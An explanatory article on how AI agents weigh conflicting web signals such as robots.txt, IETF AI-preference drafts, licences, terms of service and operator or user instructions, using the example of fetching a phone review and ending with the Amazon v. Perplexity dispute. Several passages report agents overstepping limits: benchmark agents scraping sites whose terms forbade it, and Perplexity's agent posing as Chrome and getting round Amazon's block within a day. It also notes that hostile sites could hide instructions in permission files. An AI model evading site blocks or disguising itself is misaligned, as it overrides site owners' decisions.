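# How AI agents should resolve conflicts among machine-readable permissions and prohibitions

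## The signals an agent receives and who sends them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as fetching web pages or filling in forms, to carry out a task. On the web, it encounters signals, which are statements it can read that permit or prohibit what it is about to do. Site administrators put some signals in files written for software. Others are sentences in a contract, tags on an article, or instructions from the people the agent works for.

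Signals often conflict, usually because different people wrote them for different readers. An administrator may have written the crawler rules to keep server load down, a lawyer may have written the terms of service, and the author of an article may have picked its licence from a menu. Nobody had to check that these were consistent. Some technical standards specify how to resolve particular conflicts, but none covers them all, and several of the most relevant are still drafts.

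Suppose a company is preparing a paid report on mobile phones, and someone there asks its agent to fetch the page news.example/reviews/phone and summarise it for the report. Most kinds of signal now in use on the web are relevant to that request, and at news.example they conflict.

### The parties

The site owner is whoever runs the website, here the publisher of news.example. The publisher controls the server and therefore every file and header it sends.

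The rightsholder owns the copyright in a piece of content. This is often the publisher, but a freelance reviewer may have kept the rights, and most content on a social media site belongs to the people who post it. Rightsholders have weaker means of reaching a machine than publishers do. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies that the Internet Architecture Board convened in September 2024. Participants pointed out that a site's administrator usually controls its crawler file and may give individual creators little or no say in it. Creators can instead embed a preference in the content itself, such as in an image's metadata. The preference then stays with the file until a program strips the metadata to save space or protect privacy.

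Where an agent finds a signal is poor evidence of whose preference it expresses. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* that a preference in a site's crawler file implies only that the server is its source. The preference might be the site owner's, someone else's, or a combination of several parties' preferences.

The other parties are on the agent's side. The operator is the company or person who deploys the agent and sets its standing instructions, and the user is the person who gives it a particular task. In the phone case, the operator is the company and the user is someone who works there, and they may want different things. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying language model. Developers rarely give instructions about a single fetch, but they shape the agent's habits in training and make public promises about which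 signals they will honour. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, posted on 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to honour a new shared opt-out from AI training and to keep respecting its existing crawler controls. This promise covers only OpenAI's own training and does not commit companies that build agents on its models.

### Access, interaction and use

Signals cover whether an agent may fetch a page, what it may do there, such as click a button or submit a form, and what anyone may do with the content afterwards. People can sensibly allow one of these and refuse another. A newspaper may welcome the crawler that puts its articles in a search index but object when a company trains a model on the same text. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that may check seat availability but should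 not pay for a booking until a human approves.

For about thirty years, the main machine-readable signal on the web, the crawler file robots.txt, covered only whether crawlers could access a site. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Gary Illyes of Google had repeated this point in a video, saying that the standard covers crawling, not what happens to the content later. Site owners who wanted to control use therefore had to refuse access. Where one crawl feeds both a search engine and a model, a publisher who blocks it to stay out of the model also drops out of the search results, which participants in the 2024 workshop called "collateral damage".

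They also described a timing problem. A site's preferences are visible when software fetches the page, but once a company has trained a model on the text, nobody can apply them to individual answers the model gives. An agent that fetches a page and summarises it straight away is better placed to apply them because it has the signals when it uses the text. It loses that advantage if the text comes through a search tool or cache that does not pass the signals on.

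### robots.txt

The Robots Exclusion Protocol dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. A site owner places a plain text file called robots.txt at the root of the site and writes rules in groups. Each group opens with a line that names a crawler, or with an asterisk for all crawlers that have no group of their own. Allow and Disallow lines then open or close parts of the site. The file at news.example reads:

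```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /
Allow: /reviews/
Content-Usage: ai-use=n
```

The first three lines are ordinary robots.txt. They allow access to the reviews and disallow the rest of the site, because the rule with the longest matching path applies. An agent that follows the file may therefore fetch the phone review. The fourth line comes from a newer draft and is not part of RFC 9309.

Nothing technically stops a crawler from ignoring the file. Marro and colleagues note that the major search engines have consistently followed it, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often do not. They attribute the difference to incentives, since search engines and publishers both gain from an orderly crawl.

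The protocol addresses crawlers, which are programs that move through the web by following links. It is debatable whether an agent that fetches one page named by a user is a crawler in this sense. The question doesn't need to be settled in the phone case, because the operator has given the agent a standing instruction to follow robots.txt.

### The AI Preferences drafts

The fourth line comes from the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which is writing a common language for sites to state how others may use their content. One of its two drafts covers the vocabulary, and the other covers how to attach statements to web content.

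The vocabulary has three categories. `train-ai` covers using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. `ai-use` covers giving content to such a model as input, unless the user provided that content directly. `search` covers applications whose main purpose is to select content and send users to it. Each search result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries fall outside `search`, so a site owner who permits search has not permitted the summary in the phone report.

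For each category a site can state `y` or `n`. Keller and Thomson give this example:

```
train-ai=y, search=n
```

A preference statement can allow training, disallow search and leave AI use unknown. Unknown is a third value, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a recipient should assume when a preference is unknown. If a label contains a capital letter, as in `AI-Use=n`, the parser fails and every preference in the statement becomes unknown.

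The definition of `ai-use` is unsettled on a point that decides the phone case. The working group has not yet decided whether a user who names a page by its URL has "directly" provided it (issue 249). If so, the category does not cover the review, since the user gave the agent the address.

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define two places for these statements. One is the Content-Usage line in robots.txt, which can apply to the whole site or to a named path. The other is an HTTP header, part of the metadata that a server sends ahead of a page. The phone review arrives with this header:

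```
Content-Usage: ai-use=y
```

The Content-Usage header applies only to the content of the response that carries it, while the line in robots.txt applies to every page that crawlers may fetch. A page closed to crawling has no usage preference because, under this scheme, nobody should have its content. Illyes and Thomson call this a two-stage arrangement, in which Allow and Disallow cover acquisition and Content-Usage covers use. The copy of robots.txt that is current at the time of the fetch governs, so a later edit does not affect pages that an agent has already collected.

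Keller and Thomson propose that when statements conflict, a single disallow should prevail unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict, and they expect that a contract can override both. They state that a preference is not a security mechanism, since the recipient chooses whether to follow it.

Neither draft is finished. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the date for submitting both for publication, but the group was still working on them in November. An earlier "last call", in which a working group confirms that a text is ready, failed to reach consensus. The chairs then turned to a minimal version with fewer contentious terms, according to IETF meeting notes. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Illyes and Thomson's (2025) version of the attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026 and was replaced on 19 August by one that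 expires on 20 February 2027. The September 2026 version of the vocabulary draft expires on 18 March 2027 and opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group has made progress on the meaning of training and has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. The phone case depends on a broad category that the group is still arguing over, variously called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding" (supplying a model with outside documents when it answers).

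### A shared opt-out from training

The largest AI companies have meanwhile backed something narrower. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed on 30 October 2026 that a robots.txt group could name a purpose in the place where it would normally name a crawler:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site owner who writes this objects to AI training on everything except the press kit. Existing software can already parse every line it uses, which is its attraction. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's parser drops lines it does not recognise. That would include a Content-Usage line until Google adds support for it.

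Kelley works at Anthropic, which has started to implement the scheme. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google intends to in early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not set a date. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper thinks support from these four companies could still make it a de facto standard, and regrets that it has no counterpart for search.

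A group addressed to `*` never matches the new name, so an agent or its programmer would be wrong to read the blanket `Disallow: /` at news.example as a shared objection to training. Recipients will also not all give the signal the same scope. Rijo reports that at Google it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, which is AI use rather than training.

### Reservations and licences

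The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which means that it is not one of the consortium's formal standards. TDM stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and other data. European Union copyright law gives rightsholders a way to reserve such mining to themselves, and TDMRep lets them do so in a header, in the page's HTML or in a file on the server. As headers, a reservation looks like this:

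```
tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: https://news.example/tdm-policy.json
```

The value 1 means the rightsholder reserves the right, and the second line points to the licensing terms. The reservation is a single yes or no, so it does not distinguish training a model from summarising one article, a distinction the AI Preferences vocabulary tries to make.

Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes ready-made copyright licences that authors can attach to their work. The phone review carries the licence CC BY-NC. Under it, anyone may copy and adapt the work if they credit the author and do not act for commercial purposes. On a web page the licence usually takes the form of a link:

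```
<a rel="license" href="https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by-nc/4.0/">
```

An agent can recognise a licence link mechanically, but to apply the licence it needs facts about its task that no tag contains. Those facts determine whether a summary is an adaptation and whether a paid report makes the use commercial.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an attempt to put more of those terms, including the price, into a form that software can process. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025. The site owner adds a `License:` line to robots.txt with the address of an XML file, and the file lists permitted uses and any payment due. A licence that permits search would include:

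```
<permits type="usage">search</permits>
```

A site can also require payment for access. Marro and colleagues describe Pay per Crawl, a scheme from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in which the server responds "payment required" to a recognised crawler until the crawler authenticates itself and agrees to pay. The news.example site uses neither of these, nor a TDMRep reservation.

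### Rules for behaviour on the page

None of these formats lets a site owner tell an agent which buttons it may press. Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json to fill that gap. It sits at a fixed address on the site, and an individual page can link to a different one that overrides it. Its structured rules name an action, the page elements concerned, and whether the agent may act on them:

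```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

Under this rule, an agent may press the "Post" button up to ten times an hour. Another modifier requires a human to confirm the action first. The software that drives the agent's browser can check such rules before each click and block any click they forbid, without relying on the language model's judgement.

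Rules about buttons can't cover many of the things site owners care about, so the file can also hold guidelines in ordinary language. One example forbids direct messages to users, except to the site's administrators. The model has to interpret this text, and a hostile site could hide instructions in it, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input. They have written a Python library that reads the format and a tool that generates the files, but the format is a proposal and depends on adoption. The news.example site has no such file. This matters little for reading a review, which takes no clicking, but it would matter a good deal if the agent had to log in or dismiss a payment prompt.

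### Terms of service and instructions

The remaining signals are prose. Terms of service are the contract that a site owner offers to visitors, usually behind a link at the foot of each page. An agent that fetches a single article may never load them. Those at news.example include a clause to this effect:

> You may not access this site by automated means without our written consent.

Unlike robots.txt, the clause makes no distinction between paths or purposes. It covers the reviews as much as the rest of the site.

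The operator's instructions normally reach the agent in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any task. In the phone case, the operator's instruction is "Follow robots.txt." The user's instructions come with the task. Here the user asks the agent to fetch the review, summarise it, and "ignore the terms, because we subscribe."

### The signals at news.example

| Signal | Where the agent finds it | Sender | Question it answers |
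|---|---|---|---|
| `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /reviews/` | robots.txt, group for all agents | site owner | access |
| `Content-Usage: ai-use=n` | robots.txt, same group | site owner, perhaps for others | use |
| `Content-Usage: ai-use=y` | HTTP header of the review | site owner, perhaps for others | use |
| CC BY-NC | licence on the review | rightsholder | use |
| No automated access without written consent | terms of service | site owner | access, and with it interaction |
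| Follow robots.txt | standing instructions | operator | access, possibly use |
| Ignore the terms, because the company subscribes | the task | user | access |

Nobody in this case has stated a preference about training or search, so both are unknown.

An agent should distinguish the instruction in the user's message, "Ignore the terms," from the factual claim, "We subscribe." Someone can check the claim, and a subscription agreement might contain the written consent that the terms require.

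The operator's instruction can be read in two ways. When robots.txt held only access rules, following it meant staying out of closed paths. On that reading, the agent may fetch the review and has no further duty under the file. If the instruction covers every line in the file, the agent must also respect `ai-use=n`, which the page's own header contradicts. An operator who wrote the instruction before Content-Usage lines existed will not have chosen between the two readings.

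## Telling a real conflict from an apparent one

Some of the signals at news.example only appear to conflict. In its robots.txt file, the publisher lets crawlers fetch the reviews and, in the next line, objects to giving them to an AI model as input. Software could comply with both lines by fetching the phone review without giving it to any model. An agent that mistakes such a pair for a conflict may refuse a task that nobody objected to, or override a modest request.

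Deontic logic, the study of obligation, permission and related ideas, defines conflict precisely, but its best-known system breaks down as soon as a conflict occurs. Logicians' repairs to that system provide much of what an agent needs to tell real conflicts from apparent ones.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows the usual practice of taking obligation as basic and defining the other ideas from it. If *f* stands for "the agent fetches the review", the definitions are:

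```
O f              fetching is obligatory
F f  =  O ¬f     fetching is prohibited: the agent is obliged not to fetch
P f  =  ¬O ¬f    fetching is permitted: the agent is not obliged not to fetch
```

On these definitions a prohibition is one more obligation, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition.

Signals can clash in two ways. At news.example, the Allow line permits fetching the page (`P f`) and the terms prohibit it (`O ¬f`). The agent can comply with both by leaving the page alone, because nobody has to use a permission. But the user has instructed the agent to fetch the page (`O f`), so it must either disobey the user or breach the terms. An agent nearly always has a task, so leaving the page alone usually means failing whoever assigned the task, even when it breaks none of the site's rules.

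### Why the standard logic cannot represent a conflict

Standard deontic logic combines these definitions with ordinary propositional logic and a few axioms. For the clash between the Allow line and the terms, the definitions alone produce a contradiction, and in propositional logic everything follows from a contradiction:

```
1.  P f          the Allow line
2.  O ¬f         the terms
3.  ¬O ¬f        from 1, by the definition of P
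4.  O ¬f ∨ q     from 2, for any sentence q
5.  q            from 3 and 4
```

The sentence *q* can be anything, including "the agent may delete the site's archive". A program that stored both signals as formulas of this logic could derive both a permission and a prohibition for any act.

The clash between the user's instruction and the terms runs into an axiom, which the encyclopedia labels NC:

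```
O p → ¬O ¬p
```

If an act is obligatory, omitting it is not obligatory. Applying this axiom to `O f` gives `¬O ¬f`, which contradicts the terms.

Deleting the axiom does not help much, because the logic also has a rule that whatever follows logically from an obligatory act is obligatory. If the agent ought to fetch the review, then it ought to fetch the review or delete the archive. It also ought not to fetch the review, and the remaining axioms combine these two obligations into an obligation to delete the archive. The same reasoning works for any other act, so the agent is obliged to do everything, even though the formal contradiction is gone.

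The usual interpretation of the logic explains why it is so brittle. Logicians picture a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could go, and mark some of them as acceptable. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world and permitted if it happens in at least one. All obligations and permissions depend on this single set of acceptable worlds, which must contain at least one world. This suits one lawgiver with consistent wishes, but not a website whose administrator, lawyer and contributors each had their own idea of what was acceptable.

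The same picture cannot represent a party with no view. Every act happens either in some acceptable world or in none, so every act is either permitted or prohibited. The AI Preferences drafts need a third value, unknown, because most sites have never stated a preference about most uses.

### Explicit permission and silence

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses rules about keeping animals to illustrate the difference between explicit permission and the absence of a prohibition. One norm allows people to have a cat or not. No norm mentions bobcats, so someone who keeps one can only point out that no rule forbids it.

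Legal logicians call the cat owner's permission strong and the bobcat owner's weak. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, trace strong permission to Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963) and a 1984 paper by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. Under the usual definitions, an act is strongly permitted if a given set of norms entails a permission for it, and weakly permitted if the set does not entail a prohibition. Here, "weak permission" covers only acts that nobody has also explicitly permitted.

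The `ai-use=y` header on the phone review is a strong permission, at least from whoever chose it. Nobody at news.example has stated a preference about training a model on the review.

The two kinds of permission can have different consequences even when they leave a person equally free to act. Governatori and Mullins give a simplified example from Italian tax law. Section 1 makes anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year pay tax there on worldwide income. Section 2 exempts citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy, if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Section 3 requires people who are exempt for any other reason, and who choose not to pay in Italy, to declare where they do pay. Neither a treaty citizen nor someone who stayed only a month has to pay in Italy, but the short-term visitor who chooses not to pay must file a declaration. A program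 that recorded only "not obliged to pay" would treat the two the same and be wrong about the declaration for one of them.

The same distinction applies to the terms at news.example, which prohibit automated access "without our written consent". Written consent has to be a strong permission, so even a complete absence of objections elsewhere on the site can't satisfy that condition.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) notes that strong permissions in law often work as exceptions to a general prohibition. But giving strong and weak permission separate symbols does not by itself allow a system to represent a conflict. In the system of *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019), strong permission entails weak permission, so an explicitly permitted act cannot also be prohibited. Governatori and Mullins likewise assume that the norms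 in force are consistent. An agent can use the distinction to determine whether it has a permission to set against a prohibition, but it needs to store its information differently to hold both at once.

### Recording who said what

Von Wright, and after him Alchourrón and Bulygin, separated a norm from a report that someone has issued it. "Do not fetch this page by automated means" is a norm, and it is neither true nor false. "The terms of service contain a clause against automated access" is a report, which anyone can check by reading the terms. Two norms may be impossible to obey together, but two reports of them can both be true:

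```
robots.txt, group *    permits      fetching /reviews/phone
terms of service       prohibits    fetching any page by automated means
                                    without written consent
```

This record contains no unqualified claim that fetching is permitted or prohibited, so line 3 of the derivation above never appears and nothing absurd follows. In terms of possible worlds, each source now has its own set of acceptable worlds, and one source's set does not constrain another's.

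The label has to identify a party as well as a file. A server might send `ai-use=n` in robots.txt and `ai-use=y` in a header. The site owner may have set both and contradicted themselves, or the publisher may have set one while a freelance reviewer asked for the other, in which case two people disagree. A record labelled only by file can't distinguish these cases, though an agent might reasonably treat them differently. For instance, it could ask the site owner to clarify a contradiction, but the owner's answer wouldn't settle what the reviewer wants.

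Finding the party behind a file can be hard. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, gave an example in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a July 2025 message to an IETF mailing list. A robots.txt rule on the Library of Congress website excluded crawlers from a collection of public domain material. The exclusion was not the library's policy, but a deputy librarian tried and failed to have it removed. Kahle writes that technical staff often add such rules to deal with a temporary problem and never remove them.

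Often the person who wrote a site's opt-out does not work for the site. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million reachable websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and compared their opt-outs from AI training with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies use. Settings that a vendor had switched on by default produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a vendor switched an opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% of sites when owners had to switch it on themselves.

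One template from the shop platform Shoptet accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak list. Its default allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset. On a typical Shoptet site, Shoptet therefore probably chose both to disallow training and to leave AI answers unset. Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a default counts as the rightsholder's decision. An agent that recognises the template can at least record "platform default" instead of attributing the wording to a shopkeeper who may never have seen it.

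Labels keep the record consistent, but the agent can't work out from them what to do. It could instead treat all the norms as a single system and draw a cautious conclusion from it. Governatori and Mullins consider a system in which one norm requires an act, another forbids it, and nothing ranks them. A cautious reasoner will derive neither obligation. They then consider three answers to whether the act is permitted: both the act and its omission are permitted, neither is, or the question has no answer. They favour the first, arguing that legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts and that a judge who needs to know whether the act was permitted cannot decline to decide.

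Their argument is reasonable for a court but works poorly on the web. The user and the publisher of news.example do not belong to one system with agreed principles for resolving disagreements, and no judge will rule on the fetch. An agent that applied the argument would treat a prohibition as cancelled whenever its user gave a contrary order. It is safer for the agent to keep both reports until it has a reason to prefer one.

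### Four questions

Many pairs of signals never reach that point. Four questions separate a real conflict from an apparent one:

1. Do both signals concern the same act?
2. Do both address this agent, or the people it acts for?
3. Do the conditions attached to both hold?
4. Has someone explicitly permitted or requested the act, or does one signal merely fail to prohibit it?

Two signals conflict if the first three answers are yes and the fourth turns up an explicit permission or request against a prohibition.

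An agent should answer the question about acts by looking at what its task involves, because two signals with different verbs can still conflict. Governatori and Mullins describe an English case about a company with two transport vessels, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, and two contracts to perform with them. The contracts were compatible when the company signed them, and neither mentioned the other, but after *Super Servant 2* sank, the remaining ship could not do both jobs. The company dropped one contract, and the court held the company in breach. In the phone case, an instruction to summarise and a prohibition on automated access name different acts. They conflict if the agent has no other way to get the text, but not if the user pastes it in.

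A permission may also cover less than its wording suggests. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, imagines a factory that may dump any amount of pollutant in a river as long as the fish survive. More than 100 grams a day will kill them, and another factory upstream may be dumping up to 60. On one reading the factory may dump up to 100 grams, since the fish could survive if the other factory stops. On a stricter reading it may dump only 40, the most that is safe whatever the other factory does. Website permissions leave similar questions open. `Allow: /reviews/` permits fetching reviews, but it would be a stretch to read it as permission for a thousand requests a second, particularly if other agents are doing the same. (Shi calls a permission strong when it covers every act that fits the description, whether or not anyone stated it explicitly. Readers of the logical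 literature will meet both uses.)

The addressee matters most in robots.txt, where many rules name individual crawlers. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that opted out this way, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), OpenAI's GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often disallow by name and the one they most often allow. A rule for GPTBot does not apply to an agent with a different name, so for that agent, a GPTBot disallow does not conflict with another site document that welcomes agents in general. This reading is correct, but a publisher who has blocked twenty AI crawlers by name would probably object to a twenty-first. The agent should record that as a guess about the publisher's wishes, since the publisher has not prohibited it from access.

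Conditions include purposes, dates, payment and consent. If a licence permits non-commercial copying and the site's terms prohibit commercial copying, the two don't conflict. Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether a condition holds. For example, the company may have written consent to use news.example by automated means, and the agent can't tell whether the terms prohibit the fetch until someone checks the company's subscription agreement. The agent should record which fact is missing and try to find it before weighing the publisher's wishes against the user's, because there may be no conflict to resolve.

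The last question is where agents are most likely to go wrong, because silence is so common. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web-scraping services, sorts popular sites by what their robots.txt files tell AI crawlers:

| What robots.txt tells AI crawlers | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Blocks AI crawlers by name | 12.7% |
| Blocks all crawlers, AI included | 27.2% |
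| Explicitly allows AI crawlers | 1.8% |
| Takes no position on AI | 34.1% |
| No robots.txt file | 24.2% |

More than half the sites leave the matter open, and fewer than one in fifty explicitly give permission. If the terms of a site that leaves the matter open prohibit scraping, no permission conflicts with that prohibition.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch any path that no rule in robots.txt matches. That default applies only to what the protocol covers, so a site owner who has written no rules has not waived any clause in the site's terms. Copyright has the opposite default, since copying a protected work generally needs permission unless the law makes an exception. The agent therefore has to know which default applies before it can treat the absence of a rule as leaving it free to act.

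### The test at news.example

The table applies the questions to the pairs of signals that look opposed in the phone case.

| Signals | Same act? | Same addressee? | Conditions hold? | Explicit permission or request? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Allow: /reviews/` and the terms | yes, fetching | yes, if the agent counts as a crawler | unknown: the company may have consent | yes | real if there is no consent |
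| User's request and the terms | yes, fetching | yes, the agent acts for the company | unknown, as above | yes | real if there is no consent |
| `Allow: /reviews/` and `ai-use=n` | no, access and use | yes | yes | yes | apparent |
| `ai-use=n` in robots.txt and `ai-use=y` in the header | yes, use as model input | yes | yes, for this page | yes | real if the category applies |
| `ai-use=y` and CC BY-NC | partly: model input, and copying or adapting | yes | probably: the report is for sale | yes, for model input | depends on the summary |
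| "Follow robots.txt" and the user's request | depends on how widely the operator meant it | yes | yes | yes | real only on the wide reading |

The Allow line and the terms may not actually conflict. The terms require written consent from the site owner, and the Allow line is a written statement, on the site owner's server, that crawlers may fetch the reviews. If that statement counts as consent, the terms allow the agent to fetch them. If it doesn't, perhaps because the publisher's lawyers meant a signed agreement, then the publisher has explicitly permitted in one document what it prohibits in another. The four questions help the agent identify this issue but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on how to read a contract.

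The two `ai-use` statements are the clearest conflict on the list, since they use the same vocabulary and give opposite values. But they conflict only if the category covers the agent's task, and the working group has yet to settle whether it does when a user names the page by URL. If it doesn't, neither statement applies to this agent's use of the phone review. The disagreement would still matter to an agent that found the review through a search.

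Whether the agent needs permission under the licence depends largely on what it writes. CC BY-NC does not permit commercial copying or adaptation, and the header covers only giving the review to a model as input. A summary that reproduced the reviewer's sentences would need permission that neither signal gives, but a line that only reported the phone's battery life might need none, because copyright does not protect facts.

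The operator's instruction conflicts with the user's only if "Follow robots.txt" includes the usage line. On that reading, the operator has told the agent not to give the review to a model, and the user has told it to summarise the review, which an agent built on a language model can't do without giving the review to a model. The operator could say whether the instruction includes the usage line, whereas most of the other questions here have nobody on hand to answer them.

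### How often signals disagree

The best count comes from Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*. They started with the 3,000 most visited websites in Chrome's February 2026 data and removed adult sites, sites mainly in other languages than English and sites unreachable from the United States. A language model then searched the terms of service and robots.txt of each remaining site for rules on scraping, meaning the automated collection of content. Imperial and colleagues checked a 15% sample by hand and agreed with about 98% of its labels. For 1,895 sites, the result was:

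| | robots.txt prohibits scraping | robots.txt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Terms prohibit scraping | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms do not | 101 | 269 |

Robots.txt and the terms received different labels on 1,125 sites (59%), and the terms were stricter in nine out of ten of these cases. An agent that read only robots.txt would therefore miss a prohibition on more than half of the sites. The agents in the benchmark often made that mistake. When they scraped a site whose terms prohibited it, the most common reason they gave was that robots.txt allowed it.

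Most of the 1,125 mismatches are probably a prohibition in one document and silence in the other, rather than a contradiction. The label for documents that do not prohibit scraping includes those that never mention it and those that don't exist. Of the 1,895 sites, 139 had no terms and 77 had no robots.txt. Missing robots.txt files can explain at most 77 of the 1,024 sites where only the terms prohibit scraping, but a file that exists may still contain no explicit permission. If Zyte's figure of 1.8% held for all 1,895 sites, about 34 would explicitly allow AI crawlers. The true number could be much higher, because the samples differ and Zyte may not count a general Allow line like the one at news.example.

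The labels are coarse in other ways too. Imperial and colleagues counted a robots.txt file as prohibiting scraping if it blocked every crawler or named an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. A file that blocks only ClaudeBot does not apply to another company's agent, so some of the apparent agreement between documents would disappear for that agent. Imperial and colleagues also removed sites with conditional rules to keep the labels simple. Those sites are where an agent would most need to check whether the conditions hold, and the count does not show how common such sites are.

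An earlier audit found a similar imbalance between the two documents. As *terms.txt* reports, Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three collections of text that developers use to train language models. In the year to April 2024, the share of the text covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5%. Terms-of-service restrictions already covered 45% of C4, one of the three collections.

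Popular sites aren't representative of the rest of the web. In Lawenda's data, sites on a widely used popularity ranking were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely as unranked ones to opt out of AI training. He also searched the terms pages of a sample of sites in each country for opt-outs from AI training or text and data mining, and estimated that fewer than one site in a thousand had one. Such opt-outs are narrower than a general ban on scraping, so the estimate doesn't contradict ScrapeBench. But the data suggest that an agent will find fewer contradictory documents on a small shop's website than on a major newspaper's.

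Conflicts between robots.txt and ai.txt appear to be rarer. The ai.txt file is meant to hold AI-specific permissions, and Cardillo (2026) proposed a standard location and format for it in an individual IETF draft in June. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues (2026), in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, compared the files across about 4 million domains and found that they conflicted infrequently. But few sites have an ai.txt file. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* describes a separate study that monitored more than 3 million websites and found one on only 397 of them in May 2026. As long as the file is this rare, a low number of conflicts is little evidence of whether site owners would keep the two consistent.

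Hoffmann and colleagues also found a mismatch that is easy to mistake for a conflict. Some sites publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site and links to pages that may help a language model. Some of those links led to content that the site's access-control files blocked. Such a link suggests that somebody wanted models to read the page, but llms.txt is descriptive and does not grant permission. An agent that follows the link should record the block as a prohibition and the link as a sign that the block may be a mistake.

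## Whose permission is needed: site owners, users, contracts and the law

A permission counts only if the person who gives it has the power to give it. In the phone case, the user told the agent to ignore the terms at news.example. The instruction shows what the user wants, but only the publisher can release a visitor from the terms.

In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished being free to do something from having the power to change what other people may do. A tenant is free to live in a flat but usually has no power to let a stranger move in. Similarly, a newspaper's subscribers are often free to read its articles online but have no power to authorise anyone else to read them.

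One act can also need permission from several people. Fetching the phone review uses the publisher's server, but the reviewer may have kept the copyright in the sentences the agent copies into a report. In that case, the publisher can let the agent fetch the page but may have no say over the copying. Even if the reviewer licenses the text to everyone, the publisher doesn't have to serve the page.

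| Act | Who has the power to permit it | Relevant signals at news.example |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the review | site owner | Allow line, terms of service |
| Copying or adapting its text | rightsholder, unless the law makes an exception | CC BY-NC licence |
| Using the company's subscription | site owner and the company, under their agreement | none that the agent has seen |
| Departing from "Follow robots.txt" | operator | standing instructions |

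The question of whose permission matters is harder when a user lends an agent their own access and the site owner objects. The leading case is Amazon v. Perplexity.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

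In a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity had placed orders for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent logging in to customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

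Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. It argued that an agent must identify itself and that a site owner may then decide whether to admit it. Kaba added that Comet was vulnerable to attacks that could expose customers' data and might miss the best price or delivery option. Amazon had also spent money investigating and blocking the agent. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the company has since compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

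Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. The company compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of protecting its own business. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show shoppers more advertising.

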